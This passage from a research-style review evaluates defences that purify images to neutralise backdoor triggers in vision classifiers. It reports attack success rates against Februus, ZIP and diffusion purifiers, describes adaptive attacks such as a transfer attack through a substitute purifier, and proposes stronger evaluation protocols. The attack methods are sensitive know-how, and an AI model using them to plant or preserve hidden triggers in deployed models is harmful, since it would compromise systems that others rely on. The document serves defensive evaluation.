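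When a large trigger, a sticky note, covered a quarter of a traffic sign, the attack success rate (ASR) after purification was only 1.93%, but the classifier's accuracy on the restored signs was down to 80.6%. Splitting the trigger into several pieces did not help the attacker much, and the ASR in a face-recognition test was 0.32%.

The most successful attack was a partial backdoor, which responds to the trigger only in photos of certain people. Doan and colleagues chose 50 of the 170 people in a face-recognition task. Februus reduced the ASR for these people from 97.95% to 15.24%, and accuracy on the purified triggered photos was 83.6%. This attack may have succeeded more often than the others because the classifier has to recognise the person as well as the trigger, so the trigger stands out less in the heat map. Removing more of each photo would reduce ASR further but also lower accuracy.

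These results are encouraging for small, local triggers, but they cover only a few ways of hiding a trigger from GradCAM. Another training method might succeed where the penalties failed. The attacker also did not train the classifier on photos restored by Februus, an approach that worked against ZIP.

Yu and colleagues' main experiments include no attack designed against SemPurify, so its low ASR figures apply only to attackers who have not adapted to it. The tags and embeddings are an obvious place to look for a weakness because they bypass the blur.

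### Why weak attacks make diffusion purifiers look robust

The attacker in ZIP's test only had to run the purifier and train on the results. Finding the best trigger for a given purifier can be much harder. The measurements below come from research on a similar difficulty with adversarial examples, not backdoors.

An attacker usually finds an adversarial example by following gradients, which show how the model's error would change if each pixel value changed slightly. The attacker repeatedly moves the pixels a little in the direction that increases the error. With a diffusion purifier in place, the attacker also has to calculate gradients backwards through every denoising step, which can use more memory than the computer has. The purifier also draws new random numbers on every run, so a change that works in one run may fail in the next. Averaging gradients over several runs helps but takes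 more computation.

Researchers may use a shortcut that gives poor gradients. If the attack then fails, the purifier looks robust even though a better attack would have succeeded.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of attack matters. It tested eight purifiers, five based on diffusion, with a ResNet-50 classifier and 500 ImageNet-type photos. Most of the attacks could change each colour value by up to 4/255. The table shows how often the classifier gave any wrong label after purification.

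| Attack | DiffPure | Average over eight purifiers |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, which ignores the purifier | 6.0% | 16% |
| BPDA+EOT | 15.8% | 48% |
| DiffHammer | 47.2% | 64% |
| DiffPGD | 49.0% | 66% |
| DiffBreak | 53.0% | 59% |
| DiffAttack | 60.0% | 76% |
| PGDTransfer | 63.6% | 79% |

Even without an attack, the classifier mislabelled about 5% of photos after DiffPure, so PGD added almost no errors. The stronger attacks were much more effective on the same photos. DiffBreak uses a different limit on the change, based on how different the two images look, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

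BPDA+EOT averages gradients over several runs, but it calculates them as if the purifier returned the photo unchanged. To see why this shortcut fails against some purifiers, Wang and colleagues mapped how purifiers alter clean photos. Simple filters and JPEG compression made only slight changes, so the shortcut gave useful gradients. Diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes. The attack succeeded on 78% of photos protected by a simple averaging filter, but on only 16% of those protected by DiffPure.

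Wang and colleagues designed PGDTransfer, an attack that calculates gradients through a substitute diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps and averages them over five runs. It then applies the finished adversarial example to the real purifier, which it has not queried before. This takes 2.3 minutes per photo.

Keeping the purifier secret or choosing it at random may not stop the attack. The same adversarial examples worked against all eight purifiers, so choosing one at random for each photo would leave the attack with an average success rate of 79%, compared with 58% if the defender always used ContrastDiff, the most robust of them. Wang and colleagues warn that random switching between defences may fail because the same examples can work against several of them. The attacker does need a suitable substitute for the purifier, since adversarial examples made with the averaging filter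 succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. The attacker also knew the classifier, as a backdoor attacker who supplied it would.

In another experiment, they added random noise to photos and recorded where the purified image still changed. These sensitive regions overlapped for every pair of purifiers. The purifiers also rarely restored the original pixel values and more often smoothed the changes in a consistent direction. If the same holds for triggers, one trigger might survive several purifiers, but the study did not test this.

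The study's success rates do not carry over directly to backdoors. An attacker can tailor an adversarial example to a single photo, whereas most triggers have to work on many photos. But a backdoor attacker can also shape the model, which the attacker in this study did not do.

### What an adequate test would include

None of the backdoor tests above combined a trigger chosen to survive purification with a model trained on the purifier's output.

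| Purifier | Trigger chosen against it | Model trained against it | Highest ASR reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | No | Yes, on purified photos | 80% |
| ODPure | Yes | No | 73% |
| Februus | Yes, in some tests | Yes, in other tests | 15% |

An adequate test would include an attacker who both controls all of training and chooses triggers likely to survive the purifier. Those could be coarse patterns for a purifier that blurs, or everyday objects for one that rebuilds images with a generative model. Control of training matters because many defenders use models from suppliers they can't check.

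Before building a complete backdoor, evaluators can test whether a difference survives purification by training a separate classifier to tell purified triggered photos from purified clean ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier is right with probability a on new photos, the total variation distance between the two purified distributions is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 95% would mean a distance of at least 0.90, so some model could exploit the trigger effectively. Low accuracy would be weaker evidence of safety because a better classifier might still find a difference.

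If the purifier has several settings, evaluators should test an attack prepared for each setting against all the others, and also test an attack prepared for all the settings together. Shi and colleagues tested one prepared attack against three settings. If the purifier is random, the attacker should know the probabilities but not the random numbers, and the test should include submitting the same photo repeatedly.

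When the attacker uses gradients to search for a trigger, evaluators also have to check that the search works. Its success rate should generally rise with more steps, averaging over more runs, and larger permitted changes. With no limit on the change, it should approach 100%. If it doesn't, the attack is probably flawed. Evaluators can also compare the direct attack with one developed on a substitute purifier. The direct attack should be stronger, so if the substitute attack succeeds more often, the direct attack was too weak.

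The results should include CA, ASR and PA for the worst trigger as well as the average. They should also include ASR without the purifier and the share of purified clean photos that get the target label. In ZIP's test, these figures would have separated the trigger's effect from the side effects of purification.

How long such a test takes depends heavily on the purifier. At SemPurify's speed, purifying 5% of Imagenette's 9,480 training photos would take about four minutes, plus the time to train the classifier. ODPure takes about 15 seconds per photo, so purifying 30% of COCO's roughly 118,000 training photos, the share that *ODPure* poisoned in its wrong-label attacks, would take about six days on one graphics card.
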